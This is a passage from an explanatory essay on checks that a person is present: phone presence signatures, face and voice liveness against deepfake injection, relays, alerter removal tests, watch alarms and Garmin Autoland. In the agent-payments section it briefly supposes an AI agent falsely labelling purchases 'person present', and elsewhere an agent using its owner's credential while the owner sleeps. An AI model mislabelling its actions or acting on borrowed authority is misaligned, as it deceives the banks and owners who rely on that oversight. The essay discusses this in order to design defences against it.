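The threat model covers an attacker who can submit any file, replay old messages and physically move the phone, but not one who can alter the parts of the app that run the presence check, feed false data to the sensor software or extract the key. It therefore excludes much of what malware with full control of a phone might attempt.

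The chip protects the key, but the app checks whether a person is there and then requests a signature from the chip. One of the paper's proofs nevertheless treats the chip as enforcing the presence check. Malware that took over the app's presence check could presumably request signatures without a person, even though the key never left the chip. A hardware security key avoids this weakness by sensing the touch and signing in the same device.

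A-Tag also has the harvesting problem that Gummadi and colleagues described, even if all its assumptions hold. Malware could submit a file while the owner was holding the phone to read the news. The owner's hand would pass the check, and the chip would sign a file the owner had never seen. The paper's formal definition of a forgery excludes this case because the signature came through the proper interface. A limit of ten requests a minute reduces the number of false approvals but does not rule them out.

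Most of the evaluation concerns another feature, which recognises a tagged photograph after a website has compressed or cropped it. In a test using 10,000 photographs, this feature matched 99.68% of altered copies to their originals, with about four false matches per 10 million comparisons. Tagging took 1.1 to 1.4 seconds, including one second to record the sensor data.

Gharib and colleagues did not test whether a machine could fool the presence check. They rely on an anonymous preprint, still under review, that reports a false acceptance rate of 0.00015 over 61,000 attempts on Android, or about nine errors, and no errors in 40,000 attempts on iPhones. If the iPhone attempts were independent, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 13,000 at 95% confidence. That limit applies only to attempts like the ones tested, which Gharib and colleagues do not describe. A motor designed to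 imitate a trembling hand might succeed far more often than a phone lying on a table.

A valid tag does not identify the user or show that the user read the file. It also has no trusted timestamp, so a checker cannot tell whether it was made last year or this morning. The checker could establish that a tag is recent by sending the user a file with a new nonce to tag, since the tag would have to be newer than the nonce.

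### Live faces and voices

A camera can detect a person more directly. A face check has to establish that the face matches a stored picture and that it belongs to somebody in front of the camera. A good photograph of the right person can pass the first test, so the system also needs liveness detection. Software may look for depth, skin texture, or the regular dots of a screen. Some systems set a challenge, such as turning the head. Others flash a random sequence of colours and check their reflection on the face. The sequence works like a nonce, because an earlier recording will show the wrong colours.

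NHIMG's *NIST 800-63-4 raises the bar on digital identity assurance* distinguishes two kinds of attack on a camera check. In a presentation attack, somebody holds a photograph, a screen or a mask in front of a real camera. In an injection attack, the attacker tampers with the camera, the device or the data stream so that the checker receives forged video.

A mask has edges and reflects light differently from skin, and the camera records these flaws. Injected video bypasses the camera, so it may have none of them. If the attacker generates the video during the call, the synthetic face can also turn on request, so a simple challenge no longer rules it out.

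A defence against one attack may not stop the other. If the camera signed every frame, the checker could reject video that came from elsewhere. But if someone held up a tablet showing a face, the camera would sign those frames too, so the checker would still need to detect the screen.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)'s *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) set out how organisations should verify applicants at three levels of assurance. The revision adds controls for injection attacks and forged media such as deepfakes. iProov (2025), which sells face checks, reads the rules for the middle level as requiring organisations both to detect presentation attacks and to look for signs of AI-generated media, at least when applicants do not appear in real time.

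These guidelines cover enrolment, when an organisation first establishes who somebody is. Even a perfect face check when a customer opens an account doesn't show who is using it a year later. To find that out, the organisation has to repeat the check or tie the account to something the customer still controls.

A face check has two error rates, the share of attacks it accepts and the share of genuine users it rejects. An average over many kinds of attack can mislead, because attackers choose the kind that works best. Suppose a test uses ten kinds of attack equally often, and a system stops nine of them every time but accepts one in five silicone masks. It accepts only 2% of attacks overall, but someone with a mask and five independent attempts would get in about two-thirds of the time.

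Test results also go out of date quickly, because a rate that a laboratory measured with last year's video generator may not apply to this year's. Gharib and colleagues cite 2023 research by Yan and Yang in which even cheap physical methods beat widely used systems.

Voice checks have the same two problems. Asking the caller to repeat a random phrase defeats a recording, as the headline did, but a program that clones a voice can produce any phrase. A checker on the phone also has difficulty detecting injection, because it receives only audio from equipment it does not control. Calling back on a number already on file is often more useful, since the impostor then needs access to the customer's phone as well as their voice.

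### Labelling automation openly

Another approach is to record openly whether a person or a program acted. This suits people who use automation honestly, since they have no reason to make it imitate a person if websites accept it as automation.

Google took this approach in the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which it announced in September 2025 for purchases by AI agents. The original version distinguished purchases with a person present from those without. A customer who was present approved a specific basket and price, and their device signed that approval. A customer who expected to be away signed instructions beforehand, such as what to buy and how much to spend. The bank could then see from the payment data that an agent was involved and whether the customer had been present.

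For the airline ticket an agent buys at 3 a.m., such a record would contain the customer's earlier instruction and the $400 limit, and would label the purchase as made without a person present. The airline could then send the customer the conditions in the morning.

However, if agents could choose the label themselves, a dishonest or badly designed agent might mark every purchase as "person present", particularly if banks declined fewer of those purchases. The label is much more reliable if "present" requires a fresh signature from a device that shows the basket and the price and that the agent cannot operate. "Not present" needs less proof because few people would gain by falsely claiming to have been away, although a customer who regretted a purchase might.

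### Helpers, relays and borrowed credentials

No signature can prevent a person from willingly helping someone else pass the check. An employee can leave a security key with a colleague and tell them the PIN. Replacing the PIN with a fingerprint makes this harder, but the employee can still press the sensor whenever the colleague asks or a program prompts them. The check then correctly confirms that the right person is there, but it cannot establish whether they know what they are approving. A person can also press from habit, as the drowsy train driver did.

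A relay passes the challenge to someone else. Gummadi and colleagues describe spammers who opened accounts by copying CAPTCHAs onto other websites, where visitors solved them in exchange for free content. Real people solved the CAPTCHAs in real time, but they were not the people opening the accounts.

WebAuthn prevents one important form of relay. If a fake bank website forwards the real bank's challenge to a customer, the browser adds the fake site's address to the data that the security key signs. The real bank checks the address and rejects the reply because it is wrong. This works for the same reason as Lowe's remedy, which put Bob's name in the message so that Alice could not answer him by mistake.

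The protection depends on a trustworthy browser, and it does not show where the person is. Someone can connect a security key to one computer and use software to share it with another in a different country. The website can then confirm that somebody touched the key, but not that anybody is at the screen where the purchase appears. This gap would be serious for a train or a ship, because the operator has to be at the controls.

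Engineers can limit how far away a device could be by timing its reply. Radio signals travel about 300 metres in a microsecond, so a device that answers a challenge within one microsecond must be within 150 metres. This works only if a chip replies automatically, because a person takes a few hundred milliseconds to press a button, long enough for a signal to cross a continent and return. Timing can therefore show that the key is in the cab, and a touch can show that somebody is at the key, but the system must check that both results come from the same device.

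Personhood credentials deal with a different question, which is whether an account belongs to a real and separate person. An issuer checks that somebody is a real person, usually one who has not enrolled before, and gives them a credential they can show to websites without revealing their name. Worldcoin, for example, does this check by scanning people's irises. Such credentials can help a website stop one person from opening 10,000 accounts, since that person would need credentials from thousands of others.

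The credential does not show that its holder is there now. Gharib and colleagues make this point about Worldcoin and similar systems, which they say do not tie the proof to individual actions. An agent can use its owner's credential while the owner sleeps, and the credential may remain valid after the owner's death unless it expires or somebody cancels it. Requiring a new fingerprint or face scan with each use would help, but then the evidence of presence would come from the scan, not the credential.

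### Privacy and exclusion

Stronger proof of presence often reveals more about the person. A record of every touch, with its time and device, could show an employer when somebody took a break, or show a website when they went to bed. To limit this, Gummadi and colleagues had their attester sign anonymously and, for web requests, report only that some input had occurred within the past second, not exactly when.

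WebAuthn creates a separate key pair for each website, so sites can't use the keys to recognise the same customer. A-Tag does less to prevent this tracking, although the A-Tag paper calls it privacy-preserving. The tag contains no name or sensor data, but every tag from the same installation contains the same identifier. Anyone who collects two of them can tell that they came from the same phone and, from the difference between their counters, how many files it signed in between. If someone links the owner's name to one tag, all the others can be traced to the owner too.

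Every physical test also excludes some people. A person with paralysis may be unable to touch a key, and a person who types by speaking would have produced no keystrokes for the attester to check, although *Not-a-Bot* suggests that it could later include microphones. A-Tag depends on movements shaped by nerves and muscles. Its evaluation does not report how well the check works for people with Parkinson's disease or an artificial hand, or for someone whose phone is mounted on a wheelchair. A camera check can fail for people with facial injuries, and some people cannot or do not want to show their face.

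An alternative such as a PIN or a call to staff helps people who cannot complete the usual check, but attackers can use it too. If a bank accepts a phone call whenever the face check fails, an impostor can fail deliberately and make the call. The alternative therefore has to provide similar evidence that a person is there. For somebody who cannot use a fingerprint sensor, it could be a large button on a separate device.

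The benefit has to justify these drawbacks. For posting a comment or reading an article, a website mainly needs to limit abuse, and a rate limit or an honest label on automated requests may be enough. For a large transfer, or permission for an agent to delete a company's files, it is worth using a separate device that displays the request and requires a touch. The device reveals much less about the user than a camera does, and malware on the computer cannot supply the touch.

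## Testing a presence check and the cost of making it strict

A touch sensor on a separate device makes a false signal harder to produce, but the designer still has to find out whether anything in the finished system can produce one. To do this, the designer runs a removal test, taking the operator away, leaving all the automation running and checking that the system detects the absence.

### Running a removal test

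An engineer testing a train alerter with a 90-second timeout would go through these steps:

1. List every input that can restart the timer. The wiring and the code are the best sources, because a manual may name only the inputs that somebody intended.
2. Trace each input back to everything that can cause it. A horn circuit may lead back to a handle, a pedal and an automatic sequencer.
3. Take the operator away, but leave everything else in the cab as it would be on a normal trip, including any fan, loose cable or coat on a chair.
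4. Run each automatic function alone for longer than the timeout, then run the functions in combination.
5. Confirm each time that the alarm comes on time and reaches somebody who can act.

After Hoxie, the Federal Railroad Administration asked railroads to check their alerters but left the method to them. A removal test would work.

Testing functions in combination matters because two functions can together hide an absence that neither would hide alone. Suppose an alarm sounds after 90 seconds without a reset, and one function resets the timer every 100 seconds. That function can delay the alarm but not prevent it. If a second function also resets the timer every 100 seconds, midway between the first function's resets, the longest gap is 50 seconds and the alarm never sounds.

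Testing with an empty cab shows only whether the check detects an operator who has left. To test whether it detects one who has collapsed or dozed off, testers need a volunteer to slump over the controls or shift about in the chair like a sleeper. If the machine is moving, a second person also needs a way to stop it that doesn't reset the timer.

When testing a presence check, it is easy to neglect the alarm's final stage. In March 2022 the master of the cargo ship Emma Janneke slept on watch in the Dover Strait for at least an hour and a half with the watch alarm off. Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch found that even with the system on, the alarm's final stage would have been very unlikely to wake another crew member (*The grounding of the general cargo vessel BBC Marmara*, 2023). A tester who checked only the first buzzer on the bridge would have missed this.

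A tester can check a program's liveness signal by stopping the part whose health the signal is supposed to show, as engineers did when they killed the tasks in Toyota's controller one at a time. If an AI agent needs a person's approval to delete files, the tester could ask it to delete some, leave the approval prompt unanswered and check that no approval appears.

### Why the usual test misses the fault

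In the usual test, an operator stops acting and waits for the alarm. The American pre-departure test works this way, according to the rule FindLaw reproduces. But a train waiting to depart normally has its automatic horn and cruise control off, so the alarm sounds because neither the operator nor any automation is signalling.

The test therefore can't reveal an automatic reset. The engineer needs to measure *a*, the chance that automation signals during one timeout, but the test sets *a* to zero.

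### How much a clean run of trials supports

Suppose the engineer runs 60 removal trials and the alarm goes off on time in all of them. If the alarm's true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, roughly 3/n. For 60 trials the bound is about 3/60, so the engineer can claim only with 95% confidence that the alarm fails in fewer than about 5% of absences.

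That is a weak claim for a safety device. Showing a failure rate below one in 1,000 requires about 3,000 trials without a failure, which would take 25 days on a ship with a 12-minute timeout.

Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a drug trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that a count of zero doesn't show that a drug is harmless, and recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked.

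The engineer can test a presence check more thoroughly by recording resets as well as alarms. If a component sends stray resets at random, once an hour on average, sixty 90-second trials have a 22% chance of missing it because they cover only an hour and a half. Disconnecting the brakes and recording the inputs in an empty cab for eight hours reduces that chance to about 1 in 3,000. Eight hours without a reset also amount to 320 windows of 90 seconds, which brings the upper bound below 1%.

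The bound applies only to the conditions the engineer tested. A locomotive with ten automatic functions has 1,024 combinations of on and off. Testing each function alone, every pair, all ten together and none at all takes 57 trials and leaves 967 combinations untested. If one of those always blocks the alarm, the 57 trials would not detect it. Choosing combinations at random, in proportion to how often they occur in service, would give a bound on the overall failure rate, but a rare and dangerous combination could still go untested.

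The bound also doesn't apply after later changes, because a software update, a new radio or a microphone moved to a different hook creates a system that nobody has tested. Repeating every trial each time would be impractical, but testers can use the list of inputs and causes to identify which trials a change affects.

The trials also have to be independent. Sixty trials in one parked locomotive on one afternoon, all with the same settings, may be little better than a single trial. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) shows that assuming independence can become very optimistic as tests without failures accumulate. If a cautious assessor suspects that the tests resemble one another, further clean results can eventually reduce confidence that the failure rate is below a given bound, because a very long clean run starts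 to be evidence that the tests were too alike to find anything.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that this reversal doesn't happen if the system may be completely free of faults. In one of its examples, an assessor is 70% sure that a nuclear reactor's protection system has no faults. This is a good argument for simple designs. If a sensor sits on the horn handle, where no automatic signal can reach it, an engineer can reasonably believe that automatic horn resets are impossible, and clean trials then strengthen that belief.

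### What to record at each reset

A log that contains only alarms has no entries when the operator is attentive. It also has none when a component keeps resetting the timer or when somebody has switched the check off. To distinguish these cases, the log needs the following for each reset:

- the time, and how long the timer had been counting
- the particular control or sensor that sent the signal
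- whether a hand or software operated it, as far as the equipment can detect this
- which automatic functions were running
- whether a warning was already showing

The log should also record when somebody switches the check on or off or changes the timeout. A log like this with a copy stored away from the front of the train could have shown whether the engineer at Hoxie was resetting the alerter by hand. At Port Hedland, it would have shown which button the driver pressed.

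Handwritten records are a poor substitute for automatic ones. When the cargo ship BBC Marmara ran aground off Scotland in July 2021, its deck log and its record of working hours both showed a seaman on lookout, but the officer was alone on the bridge. The UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch found that the crew routinely falsified such records to satisfy inspectors. The ship's voyage recorder was not connected to the watch alarm, so the company's auditors had to ask the crew whether the alarm was being used, and their last audit before the accident found nothing wrong.

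### Choosing the timeout

The longest safe timeout is the time it takes to reach the nearest hazard, minus the time the warnings and the response take. A ship at 15 knots covers 3 nautical miles in 12 minutes, so if a reef lies 3 miles ahead when the officer falls asleep, a 12-minute timer expires as the ship strikes it. If the alarm takes 30 seconds to reach the master, the master takes three minutes to get to the bridge and understand the situation, and the ship takes two more to turn clear, the timeout can be at most six and a half minutes.

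A shorter limit means more interruptions. For a ship at 15 knots, the trade-off looks like this:

| Timeout | Distance before the first warning | Distance before the alarm reaches the master | Prompts in a four-hour watch if nothing else resets the timer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 0.75 nautical miles | 0.9 | about 80 |
| 7 minutes | 1.75 | 1.9 | about 34 |
| 12 minutes | 3 | 3.1 | about 20 |

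The small Japanese tanker that hit a reef before its seven-minute limit ran out had missed a planned turn. According to JTSB, its master had felt sleepy but expected to stay awake because he was about to change course. The crew later set a three-minute limit, which would have prevented the accident only if he had been asleep for more than three minutes and the alarm had left enough time to turn. JTSB advises crews to set the time as short as possible, which makes most sense near a coast. In open water, 80 prompts a watch may irritate an officer more than they protect the ship.

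American freight alerters follow a fixed formula based on speed. For passenger trains outside areas with certain automatic signalling systems, the railroad sets the timing itself. It has to consider the maximum speed and the signals' capabilities, and document its reasons, according to FindLaw's *Automated monitoring*. With the reasons in writing, somebody can check later whether they still hold, for instance after the railroad raises the speed limit.

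### Alarms that crews switch off

The officer on the BBC Marmara had been drinking before and during his watch. The voyage recorder picked up loud snoring at 02:48, and the ship hit an island at 03:32. The watch alarm worked in later checks, but it was off that night, as it usually was. The officers and the master found resetting it inconvenient, and the master left its key on the bridge. If the alarm had been on and nothing had reset it after the snoring began, it would have reached the master about half an hour before the grounding, even with a 12-minute timeout.

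Between watch alarms first becoming mandatory and November 2023, MAIB completed 81 investigations of collisions, groundings and similar accidents. *Circumvention of navigational safeguards* (2023) reports that 20 of them involved a lone watchkeeper at night or in poor visibility, a disabled watch alarm, or both. Some of the 20 may therefore have had a working alarm. The figure also covers only ships that had accidents, so it doesn't show how many other crews switch the alarm off. One reason MAIB gives for disabled alarms is that they are seen as an unnecessary nuisance.

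Officers switch off watch alarms for reasons other than annoyance. In January 2026 the master of the Solong, which had collided with the tanker Stena Immaculate, testified that the watch alarm had been off because "I trusted myself". In *Waking up to the BNWAS*, Pletschke (2026) asks fellow seafarers whether they switch the alarm on for junior officers and off for the master. Making the alarm less annoying would do little to persuade a master to use it if he thinks only others need it to stay awake.

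Crews can also leave an alarm on but stop believing it. In September 2015, a remote-controlled train killed a foreman in a rail yard in Kansas City, Kansas. Operators controlled these trains with portable units that broadcast a "man-down" alarm on every yard radio channel when a unit was no longer upright. Employees told investigators that false alarms were common, mostly because operators bent over during normal work. Required tests of each unit caused more false alarms.

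When the foreman's alarm went off, everybody stopped work, but the crews first tried to tell whether it was genuine and searched for him only when it didn't stop. NTSB's *Union Pacific Railroad Employee Fatality* concludes that the frequent noncritical alarms had probably made workers less attentive to real ones. The board did not include the alarms in the probable cause, and nothing in its account suggests that a faster search would have saved him. It asked Union Pacific to make alarms for real emergencies distinguishable from the others.

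The crews' hesitation was understandable. If a yard had ten false alarms a day and one real casualty in ten years, only about one alarm in 36,500 would be real.

A stricter check can catch fewer absences overall if it annoys crews into switching it off. Suppose a strict alarm detects 99% of absences while it is on, but crews switch it off for half of their watches. If absences are equally common whether the alarm is on or off, it detects 49.5% of them. A milder alarm that detects 80% and stays on would catch many more.

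### Making a strict check easier to live with

MAIB's remedy for the nuisance is to let the radar, the chart display or infrared motion sensors reset the watch alarm, so that a busy officer rarely has to press a button. The radar and chart display are good choices because using them is part of the officer's work. Motion sensors are much riskier, as the dozing master's legs in Japan and the swinging microphone on the Columbia River suggest. With a motion sensor, the crew of the BBC Marmara might have left the alarm on for the whole voyage, but the sleeping officer might then have reset it each time he moved.

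An officer may spend a quiet watch looking out of the window, which gives the presence check no work inputs to detect. Staged warnings make these silences less disruptive. The officer can answer a flashing light with one press, and the system wakes the master only if the officer also ignores a buzzer. The yard's control units could work similarly by warning the operator first and broadcasting the alarm only if the unit stayed tilted. An operator who had bent down to throw a switch would have time to stand up before the alarm went out, but a collapsed operator would still trigger it. The delay would have to be short, because an injured worker may be lying in front of a moving train.

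The final response can also depend on the danger. According to FindLaw, when the alerter on an American passenger train fails during a trip, the train may continue if a second qualified person is in the cab or the engineer is in constant communication with another crew member. Someone is then still checking on the engineer, and passengers are not stranded.

### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping is usually the safe response for a train, but it could be disastrous in a burning tunnel, and a car that stops in a fast lane may be hit from behind. An aircraft can't stop until it has landed, so Garmin's Emergency Autoland flies it to an airport and lands it. A pilot or passenger can start the system with a button. It also starts by itself if the pilot doesn't interact with the aircraft for a certain time, or after the cabin loses pressure, because thin air can make the crew unconscious.

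Autoland first landed an aircraft outside tests and demonstrations on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers had left Aspen, Colorado, and was climbing through 23,000 feet when it lost cabin pressure. Autoland took over, broadcast "pilot incapacitation" and landed safely near Denver. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) quotes the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, as saying that reports of incapacitation were incorrect. By its account, both pilots immediately put on oxygen masks and chose to leave the system on while they monitored it. They were in cloud and ice over mountains and didn't know why the pressure had failed.

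The operator has an interest in defending its crew, but other evidence supports its account. A pilot flying nearby told AIN that after a couple of the automatic broadcasts he heard a man, apparently speaking through an oxygen mask, report the loss of pressure. A video described in AOPA's *King Air autolands in Colorado* shows two people leaving the aircraft with their bags and talking to a firefighter.

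Official statements don't settle the question. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, said that the pilot had lost communication with controllers and that the emergency system had activated (Sweeney and Ali, 2025, *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use*). The agency told The Air Current, an aviation news site, that it was investigating.

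If the operator is right, this was a false absence. Low cabin pressure is good evidence that a crew without oxygen will soon be unable to fly, but a pressure sensor can't detect whether the pilots are wearing masks. The controllers had little chance of discovering the mistake. They heard no human voice from the aircraft on the tower frequency, so they treated the aircraft as having no radio. But one of the pilots said on the emergency frequency that they could use only that channel, and somebody else explained that changing it would have meant cancelling Autoland. The silence on the tower frequency seemed to confirm the announcement, but conscious pilots would have been silent there too.

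It is still reasonable for a system to act on doubtful evidence when inaction could be fatal, because waiting for certainty could easily take too long. In 1999 a Learjet crashed in South Dakota after its pilots had failed to answer controllers for nearly four hours. All six people on board died, and investigators concluded that a loss of cabin pressure had incapacitated the pilots.

But the response needs to be more reliable if the check can mistake an able pilot for an absent one. Garmin told The Air Current that Autoland could meet lower reliability standards than the automatic landing systems on airliners because a flight without a working pilot is likely to end badly anyway. Suppose, for illustration, that Autoland fails in one landing out of 1,000 and that able pilots in the same emergency would fail in one out of 10,000. The system would save almost every incapacitated crew, but it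 would make the landing ten times as dangerous for an able one. The pilots over Colorado may have judged their own risk to be much higher than in this example, and they could still take back control.

Garmin says more than 2,500 aircraft now have the system (Walsh, 2026, *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft*), so other conscious crews will probably face the same choice. The operator called the system "binary (all-or-nothing)", and a less rigid design might serve those crews better. A pilot could press a button that changed the broadcast to "crew responding" and freed the radio while the automatic landing continued. Cancelling the landing should require more than that press, because a pilot short of oxygen can feel well and still be unfit to fly.
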